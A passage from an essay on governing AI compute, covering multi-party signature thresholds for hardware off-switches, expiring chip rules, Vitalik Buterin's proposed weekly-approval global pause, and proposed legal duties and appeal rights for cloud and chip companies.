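| Signatures needed | Chance that an abusive order passes | Chance that a necessary order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three signatures is much safer on both counts than letting one body decide alone, which would go wrong 5 per cent of the time on one count and 10 per cent on the other. A country that fears tyranny more than dangerous AI might require four signatures and accept that the bodies would fail to stop about one dangerous run in twelve.

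These figures assume that the bodies are independent. If a president can dismiss the heads of three of them, and there is a 5 per cent chance that he forces them to sign an abusive order, the risk rises to about 5 per cent, more than forty times the figure in the table. To take a smaller example, the social network X splits the keys to users' encrypted messages across three servers, so a thief who breaks into one gets nothing useful. But Cryptography Engineering's *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging* points out that X could probably get anyone's key if it controls all three. Rules on who appoints and dismisses the key holders therefore matter at least as much as the cryptography.

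More holders also mean less privacy. Sastry and colleagues note that people who vote on a training run need to know something about it, and the details may be commercially sensitive.

### Rules that expire

Aarne and Petrie also divide control of the rules that chips enforce among several parties. In their basic design, every party must sign each update, and the old rules expire after a set time. One party's refusal could then lock every chip, so a majority can extend the old rules while the parties negotiate.

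Governments could use the extension to cheat by publicly agreeing to stricter rules while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for use in their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could prove which rules they are running, and that the devices holding the signing keys could be designed not to approve two conflicting versions.

A law that expires frees the people it restricted, but a chip may stop working when its rules expire. Aarne and Petrie consider a "ratchet" that would let the rules be loosened but never tightened. Owners would then have no reason to fear an update, but whoever controls the updates could not respond to a newly discovered danger.

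### Buterin's all-or-nothing pause

In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, describes a stronger measure in case legal liability, which he prefers, is not enough. Makers would add a small trusted chip to industrial AI hardware. The hardware would run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an approval every week. Buterin wants a control that nobody can aim at a single target, so the signatures would not name a device, and the bodies could not approve one machine without approving all of them.

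Buterin's proposal is meant to make it possible to cut the world's available compute "by ~90-99% for 1-2 years", as Windows Central quotes him. He thinks that armed forces are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and that governments usually exempt them from safety laws. With shared signatures, officials could not quietly grant such an exemption. He also prefers equal limits for everyone to export controls, which assume that one's own side is trustworthy.

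The three bodies could not silence a critic by stopping their industrial AI hardware without stopping everyone else's too. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and leaving them idle would waste $960 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. That cost would discourage a frivolous pause, but it might also delay a necessary one. The bodies also could not stop one dangerous laboratory's hardware while letting hospitals and businesses keep using theirs.

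Requiring all three signatures makes an accidental pause likely. If each body has a 1 per cent chance of failing to sign in any given week, for example because of a strike or cyberattack, the chance of at least one accidental pause in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶, or 79 per cent. If two signatures were enough, the chance would fall to about 1.5 per cent, but a deliberate pause would then require two bodies to refuse.

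The design also cannot prevent every exemption. A government could order chips for its army that lack the trusted component, so inspectors would need access to factories as well as data centres. According to Coinlive, one critic called the idea naive without military enforcement, and Buterin agreed that it was a daunting task. He presents the pause only as a way to gain time, since in five years a laptop may be able to do what needs a supercomputer today.

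### Duties for companies

None of the five guardrails would directly stop a cloud company from cutting off a customer it dislikes. Sastry and colleagues do argue that cloud companies should not decide alone who meets safety conditions, because they profit from letting customers in. Liability could instead push them to keep customers out. Buterin warns that making companies other than the user liable can encourage them to restrict customers in secret. A cloud company that fears a lawsuit may find it cheaper to drop a harmless customer than to investigate.

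Private companies could hold off-switches too. Sastry and colleagues note that a chip maker could use expiring licences to enforce its own terms of service. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, has worked on a demonstration in which the owner of a valuable model lends it to a borrower, who runs it on their own machines but cannot remove the owner's off-switch. The owner has good reason to want the switch, since the borrower might misuse the model, but the borrower needs protection from arbitrary shutdown.

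A law could start by holding compute providers to the same rules they set for their customers. If Google made its cloud customers pass an outside audit before a large training run, it would have to put its own Gemini models through the same audit.

The law should also give customers a way to contest a cut-off. It could follow a 2019 EU regulation that required online marketplaces to give sellers reasons and normally 30 days' notice before closing their accounts. Cloud customers could get the same, plus an appeal to a body outside the company and continued service until it decides. Providers would need an exception for emergencies, such as an ongoing attack, but would have to justify each use to the appeal body within a few days. They should also publish how often they use the exception, or it could become routine. Customers who lose an appeal should still be able to retrieve their data, unless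 the regulator finds that the data or model is dangerous.

Cloud companies and chip makers should disclose their contacts with regulators, with a delay for genuine secrets. This would reveal when companies lobby for favourable rules and when officials informally press them to drop a customer. Such pressure is hard to challenge in court because there is no official order.

### If the powerful can change the rules

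Anti-monopoly writers can reply that these safeguards work only while powerful people choose to obey them. A company can quickly rewrite its terms of service, and a president can replace officials or apply an old law in a new way, as happened with the export law in June.

Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030 but require developers to publish the research behind their models so that others could build comparable ones. It projects that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leading laboratory. Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could pass the ban without the duty to publish, which would concentrate power instead of spreading it.

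Lawmakers could make each power depend on the safeguard that limits it, for example by letting officials enforce the ban only while the duty to publish is in force. A later legislature could still repeal the duty alone, but only in public. Safeguards differ in how many people must cooperate to remove them. One executive can change a company's policy, but repealing a statute requires a legislature, and taking back a key held abroad requires a foreign government's consent.

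The critics are right that a safeguard needs someone with independent power to enforce it. Courts and legislatures have such power, and competitors have some too, since a customer who can move to another cloud depends less on winning an appeal. Separating cloud providers from AI laboratories would also remove one motive for mistreating customers. The guardrails are a better response to the fear that officials will abuse oversight than to the complaint that a few companies already have too much power.

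Anyone judging a new proposal, from a government or a company, could ask:

- Which chips and customers does it cover, and who can add to them?
- Could fines or damages deal with the harm afterwards?
- What is the least information that would show compliance, and does the holder collect more?
- Can the holder single out one company?
- How many people must agree, and can anyone dismiss enough of them to decide alone?
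- If the holders cannot agree, does the restriction end or do the machines stop?
- Do the people affected get reasons, and can they keep working while they appeal?
- Do the holder's own laboratories and armed forces have to obey the same rule?
- Who could change the answers to these questions, and would anyone outside find out?
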